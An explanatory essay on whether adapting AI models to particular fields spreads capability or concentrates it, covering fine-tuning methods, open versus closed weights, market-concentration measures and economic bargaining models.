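# Does specialising AI models for particular domains spread advanced capability or concentrate it?

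## What specialising a model means and how concentration is measured

Specialising an AI model means changing an existing general-purpose model, or the material it works with, so that it performs better for one field, firm or task. Most of these models are large language models, which produce text and computer code in response to text. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general models from scratch and are called frontier developers. Many more companies, now including law and finance firms, adapt a model that someone else has trained, called the base model.

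Observers disagree about whether this makes businesses less dependent on frontier developers. In *Small but mighty* (2026), the law firm CMS set out the hopeful case that businesses tuning smaller models on their own institutional knowledge would depend less on a handful of proprietary providers. But CMS also cautioned that newer general models have often overtaken specialised ones, and that some recent specialised models are built on Chinese base models, which replaces one dependence with another.

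That disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it comes from counting different things. Suppose a hundred law firms each own a model that reads contracts well, all built on one supplier's base model. Counting capable firms would suggest that power is spreading, while counting suppliers would show no change.

### How developers make a general model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text it produces from the text it is given. Training sets those numbers. Most developers keep the details of training private, but the Allen Institute for AI published the whole process for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it stage by stage.

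Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a short piece of text) in a huge collection of documents, and each error shifts the weights slightly towards a better guess. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A midtraining stage then used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a third stage used 50 or 100 billion tokens to train the model to handle longer documents.

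At this point a model can continue a text but is not yet good at doing what a user asks, so it goes through post-training. Ettinger and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. They then used preference tuning, which shows it pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Roughly speaking, a model gets its knowledge from the early stages of training and its way of working from the late ones. Someone who adapts the model either returns to one of these stages for more training or changes only the input.

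### From prompting to retraining

Prompting is the shallowest way to specialise a model. The user writes instructions, background and perhaps a few worked examples into the text the model receives. The weights do not change, the effect ends with the request, and the user needs only ordinary access to the model.

Retrieval automates the supply of background information by using a search system to find relevant passages in a store of documents, such as a firm's past contracts, and add them to the prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which gave the method its name, distinguishes the memory held in a model's parameters from an outside memory that people can inspect, correct and replace as the world changes. The original system also trained the model to use its outside memory, but many current systems leave the weights unchanged, so a company can build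 one around a model it does not control. Retrieval suits information that changes often or is too bulky to train into a model, as the technology writer Ben Lorica argues in *What I learned from companies training their own models* (2026). It works less well when the task requires familiarity with a system or a way of reasoning, because a model can be given the right manual and still be unable to apply it.

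Everything deeper changes the numbers the model runs on, and so requires either a copy of the weights or a supplier willing to alter them on the customer's behalf. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is the cheap way to do it. A model stores its weights in matrices, which are grids of numbers. Full fine-tuning lets every entry in every grid move. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and adds a correction to it:

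W′ = W + γBA

Here B and A are two thin matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million entries. At a "rank" of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, and together they have 131,072 entries, less than 1 per cent of the original. B starts as all zeros, so the model is unchanged when training begins. *LoRA* (2021) reports that on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 but the memory needed by only a factor of three, because the frozen original still has to fit on the machine. The correction is a small file, so one server can hold a single copy of a base model and run many customers' corrections on top of it, which is a large part of why companies can rent out this kind of training.

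Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that sells model training as a service, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in *LoRA Without Regret*, using ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of examples, but less efficiently once the data exceeded what its thin matrices could hold. The supervised comparison measured prediction error, and two models with equal error can differ internally. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) examined the altered matrices and found that the two methods produce very different structures. Two models with matching scores on the training task may therefore behave differently on other tasks.

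Continued pre-training repeats the first stage of training, in which the model predicts the next token, on large amounts of domain text such as court judgments or medical papers. According to Lorica, this changes what a model knows about a field, and it matters most when public training data represent the field poorly. LoRA is least suited to this kind of training because the datasets are so large. The gains vary by field. *ADEPT* (2025), a paper on the method, contrasts medicine, which relies heavily on remembered concepts, with mathematics, which relies more on reasoning.

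Specialising a model can make it forget older skills, because new training overwrites some of the numbers that held them. Companies usually mix general text in with their own to limit this, but a company working from downloaded weights seldom has the original training data to mix in. Amazon argues that such a model may get worse at basics like following instructions. Amazon has a commercial interest in this claim, since it sells a service that supplies its own curated data for the purpose. Companies can substitute other general data, but lacking the original data is still a real handicap.

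The last method is post-training with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, describes the process. The model produces several answers to each prompt, a program called a grader scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the guide's example, the model judges whether a company's security policy covers a given question. Half the score depends on whether it picks the right label, and the other half comes from a second model that rates the explanation. Lorica observes that companies often run such training inside a replica of their own product, so that the model practises with the tools it will later use.

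Reinforcement learning is the most demanding method for the company doing it, but it does not change the model most. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, the model tried about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each. If each attempt yields one bit of information (right or wrong), the run delivers about 320,000 bits, and even a rank-1 LoRA on that model had about 3 million parameters in which to store them. Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. The scarce resource is a good grader. In its guide, OpenAI advises customers to check that qualified experts, working separately, agree on the answers, and that lucky guesses do not score well. It also notes that a model that never succeeds at a task cannot learn it this way. Reinforcement learning makes occasional success frequent, so the company depends on the base model's supplier for a model that already succeeds occasionally.

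### Whose copy, and whose servers

A closed model stays on its developer's machines or those of a licensed cloud provider, and customers send requests to it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, which anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* (2026) explains that the training data, code and methods behind such a model typically remain private. A fully open model such as Olmo 3 comes with all of these.

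A company that holds a model's weights controls its own deployment. It can keep confidential data in-house, and the supplier cannot switch off a copy the company has already downloaded or raise its price. But the company cannot trace what data the model was trained on or, as AI Central points out, independently reproduce the model's abilities. It must also wait for the developer to release a better version.

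Adapting a model on a vendor's servers is different because the vendor can withdraw the training service or the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that on 7 May 2026 the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. From 6 January 2027, existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs, though their existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the underlying base model. The reinforcement fine-tuning service supported only o4-mini, and OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for both o4-mini and its tuned versions, so customers who used the service keep their data and graders but lose their tuned models.

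Vendors can offer much deeper access than OpenAI did. Amazon's Nova Forge lets customers start from intermediate versions of its Nova models, saved at the pretraining, midtraining or post-training stage, and blend their own data with Amazon's. AWS promises on its sales page, *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*, that "Every model you build stays yours". But customers train these models with Amazon's cloud tools and, according to AWS, import the result into Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. Owning such a model has some value, but the model is hard to move to another supplier.

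In a common middle case, a company adapts an open-weight model on rented machines. *One Year of Tinker* (2026), from Thinking Machines Lab, describes a service where the customer writes the training program and keeps control of the data while the lab runs the hardware. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises a similar arrangement for open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. The customer depends on its host for computing, but the base model is public, so a customer that has kept its data and code can repeat the work elsewhere.

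### Four things that can be concentrated

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold a market, an input or a capability. Adaptation could affect at least four kinds of concentration, which need not rise or fall together.

Adaptation most directly affects the ability to do specialised work. The spread of that ability can be measured by how many organisations can produce, for example, a reliable contract review with a model they control or can readily replace. Power over price is separate and depends on whether customers can go elsewhere, which economists call contestability. A firm with a usable adapted model in reserve can bargain with its supplier even if it never switches, so a supplier with a large market share may still have quite weak power over price.

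If adapted models are cheap, they may take a large share of usage but a small share of revenue, so the market could look dispersed when measured in tokens and concentrated when measured in dollars. Adaptation has the least effect on how concentrated possession of the strongest general models is, because even a thousand legal models built from existing bases would not increase the number of companies able to train the next frontier model.

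### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

For markets, the standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. With N firms whose percentage shares are s₁, s₂ and so on,

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, whose squared shares add up to an index of 2,600. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000, as in the Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2000). Some economists write shares as fractions, which makes the maximum 1, as ProMarket's *An Explainer on How Market Concentration Is Measured* (2024) notes. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. One firm with half a market adds 2,500 points, while ten firms that split that half equally add 250 in total. American competition agencies regard a market above 1,800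 as highly concentrated and one between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated. In merger cases, a high score creates a legal presumption of harm, but companies may rebut it, according to the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. The index also can't be calculated until someone has defined the market.

The definition matters a great deal for AI. In a hypothetical market for contract-review software, three sellers each build on one of two base models, Alder or Birch. Adapting a base model then becomes easy, and seven new sellers enter. In the table, a base model's share is the share of software sales that come from products built on it.

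| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers on Alder | 50, 20 | 20, 15, 15, 10, 10 |
| Sellers on Birch | 30 | 10, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| HHI of the software market | 3,800 | 1,250 |
| Base-model shares (Alder, Birch) | 70, 30 | 70, 30 |
| HHI of base-model supply | 5,800 | 5,800 |

The software market has gone from highly to moderately concentrated, and the supply of base models has not changed at all.

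Now suppose that Alder is open-weight and free, while Birch is closed and charges a fee. Birch then earns all the revenue in the base-model market, so the index measured by revenue is 10,000, the highest of the three readings. But Birch has rather limited power over price, because it can charge no more than its advantage over a free rival is worth to its customers.

The index also doesn't measure vertical integration, where one company operates at several levels of supply. If Birch's developer bought the largest seller that uses Birch, neither HHI in the table would change, although the developer would then compete with four of its own customers. An index of market shares also doesn't show who holds the strongest general models. To find that out, researchers compare the models themselves, often using the capability lag, which is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best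 closed ones.

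## The economic arguments on each side

The case that specialisation spreads capability starts with how a model's costs divide up. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic study of the AI market, distinguishes three costs. Pre-training a foundation model, a large general model that others can adapt, takes a very large fixed sum. Adapting it to each area of use takes a further, much smaller fixed sum. Running it then costs little per answer.

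If these costs are F, A and c, a company that builds everything itself pays F + A + cQ to produce Q answers. If it starts from a free open-weight model, it pays only A + cQ, because the base model's developer has already paid F. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing alone for Gemini Ultra, a 2023 Google model, cost $130 million, so avoiding F allows many companies that could never have trained such a model to enter the market.

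A company with a cheap model can rival a frontier developer in the company's own field only if adapting the model is also affordable, the company has something the developer lacks (usually private data), and a somewhat weaker model can do the work well. These are factual assumptions, and any of them could turn out to be wrong.

### Whether the cheap route stays open

The hopeful case depends on somebody continuing to pay F and give the resulting model away. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta did this with its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising and had entered the race too late to sell a model that trailed the leaders. Such reasons can lapse, and in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that very few businesses have a financial reason to build open models now that competing costs billions of dollars. The clearest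 exception is Nvidia, which sells chips to the people who use these models. The hopeful case would fail if the leading open-weight developers kept their best new models closed or charged licence fees that cancelled out the saving. It would fail slowly, because companies could keep using the copies they already had as those copies aged.

Korinek and Vipra argue that adaptation is cheap because it needs less time, data and computing than pre-training, and because a company usually has relevant data already. They acknowledge that exact figures are hard to get. Their scheme also counts the cost of adaptation, A, once for each area of use, but a company that wants to keep up with newer base models may have to pay much of it again at each change. If the yearly cost of repeated training, expert grading and upkeep exceeds what the company saves by not using a frontier developer's service, owning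 a model makes sense only for other reasons, such as confidentiality.

On whether a weaker model will do, Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* (2026) that a lack of intelligence seldom holds an organisation back. They imagine a tax authority that uses AI to flag suspected fraud. Existing models can do much of the analysis, but officials must justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a cleverer model speeds that up very little. Lambert sees a large unmet demand for small models that do one dull task perhaps ten times faster and a hundred times more cheaply than the best closed ones. But he also reports that businesses trying open models still find the closed ones better at most things. The premise that a weaker model will do looks sound for work that can only be done so well, such as sorting invoices. It looks weak for open-ended work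 such as software engineering, which Garicano and Saa-Requejo treat as a special case. It would be wrong for routine work too if customers went on paying many times more for the newest model to do it.

### The private-data argument

The best-known advocate of this argument is Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. At Davos in 2026, he spoke of "firm sovereignty", meaning a company's ability to embed its unwritten knowledge in models it controls (Digital Watch, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*). In an essay that June, he urged companies to build a "learning loop" of private tests, internal data and training (reported by The Decoder). Microsoft sells the cloud services on which a company would build one. Alex Karp makes a similar case, and his company, Palantir, sells a platform for using AI models without exposing company data. Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech’s top executives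 warn enterprises are giving away too much*, points out how well both men's arguments suit their companies' businesses.

The argument does not depend on them, though. Vipra and Korinek had already observed in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that a healthcare provider can adapt a model with the treatment records it holds, while OpenAI would have to buy such records if it wanted to offer healthcare itself. Amazon, by contrast, sees the sales data of the merchants on its site and has been accused of using it to compete with them. A model developer can't see a shoe manufacturer's past records in this way, so Vipra and Korinek thought it might struggle to replace the firms in a sector entirely.

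A market in company data has since developed. Financial News (2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic buy other companies' internal chats, emails and code histories through intermediaries. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) describes offers of $350,000 to $1.8 million for a company's files. Google paid $10 million for the data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). Developers can also buy sector knowledge without buying company records. The Information describes start-ups that hire experts in medicine, law and software to produce training data, and that build imitations of office programs for training models.

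Those who think specialisation spreads capability can reply that many of the companies selling their data are defunct or failing, while a working hospital or law firm has duties of confidentiality and a strong incentive to protect its advantage. These duties and incentives protect knowledge unique to one firm much better than knowledge common to a sector. If ten law firms hold similar contracts, a developer needs only one of them to sell, and the seller does not bear the other nine firms' losses. The data that stays private is the kind only one company has, such as the fault history of its own machines. It may make that company much better at its own work without giving it anything to sell to others.

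Nobody has yet shown how much this data helps in training. According to Newsroom America's summary, no company has published tests comparing training on real workplace data with the alternatives. High prices show that buyers expect a benefit, but that is weaker evidence than a measured benefit would be.

Advocates of the private-data argument also tend to overlook that a company can use its data without training a model. It can supply the data to a closed frontier model through retrieval, and so benefit from the data while remaining just as dependent on the frontier developer. Comparing a frontier model that retrieves the company's records with a smaller model trained on the same records would settle the matter. The private-data argument supports independence only if the smaller model performs better, or nearly as well at a much lower price.

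### One model for many fields

The opposing case rests on the same cost structure. Because F is so large, the average cost of an answer falls as a developer sells more of them, which is an economy of scale. Korinek and Vipra also stress economies of scope, because a single model can edit prose, plan holidays, check code and give health advice. Serving n fields from one base model costs F + nA, while building n separate models costs n(F + A), so sharing the base model saves (n − 1)F.

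This is a strong reason to expect few base models, but it does not show who benefits from them. The owner of a closed model can keep the saving, whereas the developer of an open-weight model passes it on to everyone who downloads it.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) disputes the economies of scope. Training on one task can damage performance on another, an effect known as negative transfer, so the paper predicts that a system that both folds laundry and predicts protein structures will fall short of one dedicated to proteins. It allows an exception for general systems that recover specialisation internally, for example through dedicated submodels. That exception weakens the argument considerably, because a frontier developer could build specialised parts into its own product. The paper also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that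 no method beats every other when averaged over all possible problems. But the jobs people pay for are a tiny and closely related selection of those problems. Drafting a contract, for example, has a lot in common with drafting a report.

A theorem in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a condition under which specialist models have no advantage over a general one. For each task t, it defines an excess loss, Δₜ, as the gap in next-token prediction between the best that a model's internal representation allows and the best possible with full knowledge of the relevant facts. This excess cannot be negative, so a general model with zero excess over a mix of tasks must have zero excess on each of them, and no specialist can beat it on any task in the mix.

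Real models only approach zero excess, and a small average excess can hide a large one on a single task. Suppose the overall excess is ε, an average of the Δₜ weighted by each task's share of the data, wₜ. Then the only guarantee for a single task is that Δₜ ≤ ε/wₜ. If ε = 0.001 and a task makes up a thousandth of the data, the excess on that task could be as high as 1. In natural-log units, that means the model typically gives the right token only about 37 per cent of the probability it should. The theorem also doesn't cover tasks absent from the data or account for cost.

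Absorption therefore depends largely on what frontier developers choose to train on. Lambert expects them to pull further ahead in fields such as law and healthcare, where the material is not on the public web and open developers cannot easily copy the work. Those fields also have a lot of money in them. A developer has much less reason to pay for training data on, say, the maintenance of one make of loom. If this reasoning is right, general models should overtake specialised models first in the large, lucrative professions and last in obscure niches. Adapted models that kept their lead in law or medicine through several generations of general models would be strong evidence against this reasoning.

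### Tipping, and how a forecast changed

A market tips when increasing returns put one or a few companies so far ahead that the rest stop competing. In September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead, Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several. They expected intense competition among weaker models, and thought one or a few producers would probably lead, with many other companies adapting or deploying their models. Production of base models would then be concentrated while specialised work spread, although the paper expressly leaves out companies that adapt models for others.

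By March 2024, the revised abstract of Korinek and Vipra's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024) referred only to "a tendency towards concentration". The November 2024 version describes fierce competition. Sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users choose between two answers, and OpenAI's best model had only about a 55 per cent chance of beating Google's. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. But revenue was much less evenly spread. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft products built on GPT-4 accounted for 69 per cent of spending on generative AI.

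Korinek and Vipra still accept the mechanism, but they now treat monopoly as a future risk rather than a description of the present. They point out that digital platforms also went through years of losses and rivalry before a shake-out. Because fierce competition today is compatible with monopoly later, the theory is hard to refute by looking at the market at a single point in time. Stronger evidence against it would be several more years in which training costs multiplied and the number of leading developers did not shrink. That could happen if the market grows as fast as the cost of serving it, and Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear which will rise faster.

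Economies of scale and scope, network effects, feedback from user data and customer inertia can all tip a platform market towards a dominant firm. Network effects are weak in AI, because one person benefits little from a stranger's use of ChatGPT. Inertia is stronger, although a business that sends its requests through software can switch suppliers more easily than a person can change habits.

User feedback bears most directly on specialisation. Nadella warns, in the post that Nolan reports, that models learn from the "exhaust" of use, especially users' corrections, so customers teach a supplier how to compete with them. Garicano and Saa-Requejo answer that corporate contracts usually bar developers from training on this material. If they are right, the customer keeps the corrections and can benefit by training on them. Korinek and Vipra add that user data is not the main source of improvement,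 and cite work by the economist Joshua Gans in which lagging firms can gain ground if each extra batch of data helps less than the one before. There would be more reason to worry if contracts allowed developers to learn from business customers and models then improved visibly in those customers' fields.

Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop that platforms never had, in which a developer with better internal models can use them to write code and do research, and so build the next model faster. Adapting a model for legal work does nothing to offset that advantage. The loop would widen the capability lag unless progress becomes harder as fast as the tools improve. Lambert puts the lag at a fairly stable 6 to 18 months and expects it to widen.

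### Suppliers that compete with their customers

A base-model developer may also sell the finished product, or own the computing its customers depend on. Korinek and Vipra describe integration in both directions. Google designs its own AI chips, and both Google and Microsoft have built models into their office software. A specialised firm risks foreclosure, in which a supplier that competes with it withholds an input or offers it on worse terms. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which gave those companies an advantage over their competitors.

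Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that integration can also lower prices, because one company adds a single profit margin where two companies would each add their own. It can improve the product too. Lambert argues that closed developers gain from controlling everything between the chip and the user's screen, while the developer of an open model has to make it work with everyone else's equipment. So a sector firm that loses to an integrated rival may have lost fairly. The sign of foreclosure would be a supplier giving worse terms or delayed access only to its competitors.

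Open weights give a firm some protection against foreclosure, but adaptation can still become part of an integrated supplier's business. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella explains that Microsoft is building its own models partly to license them to enterprises for further training.

### Are models becoming a commodity?

If buyers come to see competing models as interchangeable, price competition should take away their makers' power, however much the models cost to train. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that this is already happening. They write that switching suppliers is a "configuration change" and that cheap open-weight models put a ceiling on what anyone can charge. They compare the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5, at $1.15 per million tokens of output, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at $25. But plenty of customers still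 pay the higher price, which suggests that many buyers do not see the two as interchangeable and that the ceiling, though real, leaves room to charge more for a better model.

They also overstate how much the customer keeps. They write that the tuned model always stays with the corporate user, which is true for open-weight models but not for models that customers have tuned on OpenAI's servers.

Anthropic's accounts are also some evidence against the commodity argument. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that the company expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $4.8 billion in the first, and its first operating profit, of about $559 million. They reply that a developer must put its profits into the next training run or lose its lead, just as the British company EMI lost its lead after inventing the CT scanner. One profitable quarter cannot settle the question,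 but the commodity argument would be wrong if leading developers kept wide margins for years while capable open models were freely available.

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, goes further, claiming that open models have reached frontier performance and that pre-training gives no lasting protection against rivals. The first claim conflicts with the lag that Lambert describes, but the second is better supported. Grogan notes that OpenAI used less computing to pre-train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and got the improvement from post-training, the stage where sector firms can most easily take part. However, post-training at the frontier is becoming expensive too. Gizmodo relays a report that Anthropic's leaders discussed spending up to $1 billion on simulated workplaces in which models practise tasks. The large fixed cost may therefore be moving from pre-training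 to post-training.

Even if models become a commodity, the profits may go to another concentrated layer of the industry. Javaid Sofi, writing in ProMarket in 2026, compares Nadella's advice with Microsoft's strategy for personal computers, when it licensed its operating system to every manufacturer and let them compete away their profits on the machines. Interchangeable models would benefit the cloud companies in the same way, and three of those companies hold about 63 per cent of their market. Sofi still thinks the advice is worth taking, provided companies can also move their data and tools between clouds. Garicano and Saa-Requejo see the profits going to chip and memory makers and to businesses that reorganise their work around AI. On either account, sector firms gain bargaining power over model developers but still depend on whoever owns the hardware.

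### Routing work among specialists

A single specialised model is of little use to someone with questions in many fields. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes offering thousands of models as one service. "Judge" models would rate the others on qualities such as factual accuracy or legal knowledge. A "router" would then read each request, split it up if necessary, and send it to the most suitable model, taking price and speed into account. Small developers could find customers with a model that is good at only one thing. Several of the paper's authors work at Martian, a company that sells routing.

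The economic reasoning is uneven. Quirke and colleagues cite Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, under which two parties gain by specialising even if one is better at everything. They gain because the better party's time is scarce. Software can be copied, so a superior general model can do both legal and medical work, and the theory applies only to the extent that computing power is scarce. They also cite Condorcet's jury theorem, in which a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. The theorem requires voters to err independently, and a hundred models adapted from the same base probably share many of its mistakes. Their appeal to Hayek is more persuasive. He argued that useful knowledge is scattered among people and that nobody can gather it all in one place, which is a fairly good description of private company data.

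A simulation gives the idea some support. *Economy of Minds* (2026) set up a market in which AI agents bid for parts of financial research tasks, then added a generalist with access to all four available tools. The specialists kept winning auctions. The paper's explanation is that the generalist's limited instructions had to cover every kind of work, while each specialist's were tuned to one narrow problem. This result is about how to divide up work and doesn't address who owns the agents. One frontier developer could run every agent in such a market and keep the gains from specialisation inside its own product.

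Independent specialists also need a way to reach customers. Quirke and colleagues concede that people gravitate towards a single interface that does everything, and that this keeps specialised models from winning users even when they are better in their niche. A popular router could bring them users, but its owner would decide which models got the work. Routing would spread capability and revenue only if customers could change routers easily and the routers regularly sent paid work to smaller developers' models.

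## Formal models of who gains from adaptation

Much of the argument about specialisation depends on how the developer of a base model and the company that adapts it divide the gains. Economists study this with games, mathematical models in which companies choose in turn, each expecting the others to respond in their own interest. A game shows what follows from its assumptions but not whether they fit the market, and few economists have yet fitted such games to data.

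### The outside option

What a company can bargain for depends on its outside option, meaning the best it can do without a deal. For a buyer of a closed model, that may be an open-weight model adapted to its own work. Let V be what a year's work is worth to the company when the closed model does it, and W what the same work is worth when the adapted open model does it. Adapting the open model costs A a year, and running it costs c for each of Q answers. The company gains V − P from the closed model if the yearly fee is P, and W − A − cQ from the open one. It will pay the fee only if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means

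P ≤ (V − W) + A + cQ

The closed developer can therefore charge at most the extra value its model provides plus what the customer saves by not having to adapt and run its own model.

In an invented example, an insurer needs 10 million answers a year, which are worth $1 million from the closed model and $900,000 from the adapted open one. Adaptation costs $100,000 a year, and running the open model costs 1 cent per answer, or $100,000 a year. These figures cap the closed developer's fee at $300,000. If adaptation became free, the cap would fall only to $200,000. If a new closed model raised the value of the answers to $1.3 million, the cap would double to $600,000. Cheaper adaptation can therefore affect the cap less than a widening gap in quality.

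Open models protect small buyers much less than large ones, unless the developer charges everyone the same price or a vendor spreads the cost of one adapted model over many small customers. Suppose a small insurer needs only 1 million answers, worth a tenth as much in total, but would pay the same $100,000 to adapt a model. Adapting an open model would lose it money, so its outside option is to do without AI. The developer could therefore charge it up to $100,000, or 10 cents an answer, compared with 3 cents for the large insurer.

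The cap is not a forecast of the fee, because competition between closed developers can push the fee well below it.

### Dividing the surplus

Bargaining determines where the fee settles below the cap. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that negotiates separately with several competing firms. Each negotiation follows the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule under which the fee maximises the product of the two sides' gains, weighted by their bargaining power. With a subscription fee, the developer gets roughly a share φ of the joint gain, where φ is its bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1.

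In Tsoy's main model a firm that refuses the deal works without a language model, and rival providers and open-weight models appear only in a brief extension. Applied to the large insurer, whose alternative is an adapted open model, the same rule gives

fee = S + φ × (cap − S)

where S is the developer's cost of serving the customer. If S is $100,000 and the two sides have equal power, the fee is $200,000, and every dollar off the cap takes 50 cents off the fee. The insurer benefits from the open model without ever using it.

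So far the gain to be divided has been fixed, but in practice its size depends on how much work each side puts in. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, study that problem. The two sides first agree that the developer will receive a share δ of the revenue. The developer then builds a general model with performance α₀, and a specialist raises its performance to α₁ in one field. Revenue equals the final performance. If the developer's costs are c₀ times the square of the performance it builds, and the specialist's are c₁ times the square of the improvement it adds, each side invests in proportion to its share:

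α₀ = δ / 2c₀

α₁ − α₀ = (1 − δ) / 2c₁

If the developer takes all the revenue, the specialist therefore does no work. Even a developer free to dictate the split would share revenue if the specialist could improve the model more cheaply than the developer could. The developer's best share is then c₀/(2c₀ − c₁), where c₀ is its own cost and c₁ is the specialist's. This is two-thirds when the specialist's costs are half the developer's, and never less than half. Laufer and colleagues compare this with Apple, which lets outside developers build iPhone apps and shares the revenue because good apps make the phone more valuable. If the specialist's costs are equal to or higher than the developer's, a developer that can dictate the split takes all the revenue.

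In the same equations, halving the developer's share halves the performance of the general model it builds, so a very tight price cap could slow the progress of base models. In practice the link is weaker, because frontier developers also earn money from the public and invest to keep up with one another.

In *Fine-Tuning Games*, a side that rejects a deal normally gets nothing, so the specialist's only threat is to keep the technology out of its field. If the specialist could adapt an open model instead, any deal would have to leave it at least as well off as that alternative, so the open model would again cap the price.

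When there are many fields, Laufer and colleagues sort specialists into contributors, who improve the model before selling it, free-riders, who sell it as it is, and abstainers, who stay out. A specialist contributes if a little extra work would raise its share of the revenue by more than the work costs. Tsoy's model suggests that contributors may become less common as a base model's market grows. In that model, the developer and its customers can both pay for training that reduces costly errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice. A customer's own data is better suited to its task, but the developer's training benefits every customer. With enough customers, the developer may do so much of this training that the customers stop doing any.

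### Choosing a fee and a degree of openness

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, add a rival developer and a second period. In the first period, an incumbent developer sets a high or low fee and decides how open to make its model. Openness, η, is a matter of degree and covers everything the developer provides that makes its model easier to adapt, including weights, documentation, tools and permissive licence terms. Another company, the deployer, then chooses how much to invest in adapting the model, and people use the resulting application. In the second period, an entrant offers another model at the low fee, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

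Earlier work affects that decision in two ways. Published tools and configurations that helped the deployer adapt the first model can also help with the second, which lowers the cost of switching. For example, DeepSeek built one of its models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with the same architecture, and a single public training toolkit supports both. But as people use the application, the deployer also learns how the incumbent's model fails and how best to adapt it. This knowledge is specific to that model, so it lowers the cost of staying.

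If Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts of use in the two periods and k is the strength of this model-specific learning, the costs of adaptation in the second period are proportional to

staying: Q₂² / (1 + kQ₁)

switching: Q₂² / (1 + η)

By then both developers charge the low fee and are fully open, so the deployer stays with the old model if kQ₁ ≥ η, meaning that its private experience with that model saves at least as much as public, reusable work saves on the new one.

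The incumbent has three possible strategies, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. In one of their illustrations, the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the fee can be 2.5 or 0.5, and full openness is 1.5. Their formulas then give these results:

| | Harvest | Defend | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of learning, k | up to 0.19 | 0.19 to 0.24 | 0.24 to 0.27 |
| First-period fee | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
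| First-period openness | 1.5 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 1.14 to 1.5 |
| Model used in the second period | entrant's | incumbent's | incumbent's |

When learning is weak, keeping the deployer would cost too much, so the incumbent opens its model fully, charges the high fee while it can and lets the deployer leave. When learning is stronger, it keeps the high fee but withholds material that would help a rival. When learning is stronger still, it cuts the fee, and the deployer uses the model heavily and becomes so practised with it that the incumbent can open the model again without losing the deployer. A low price and a generous release can therefore be a way to keep a customer, so they are weak evidence that the customer is free to leave.

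Experience that carries over to other models has the opposite effect. In an extension where some experience carries over, it is harder for the incumbent to keep the deployer, and the Dominate strategy can disappear. A company that wants bargaining power may benefit most from the products of adaptation it can reuse with a different base model, such as cleaned data and a good set of tests.

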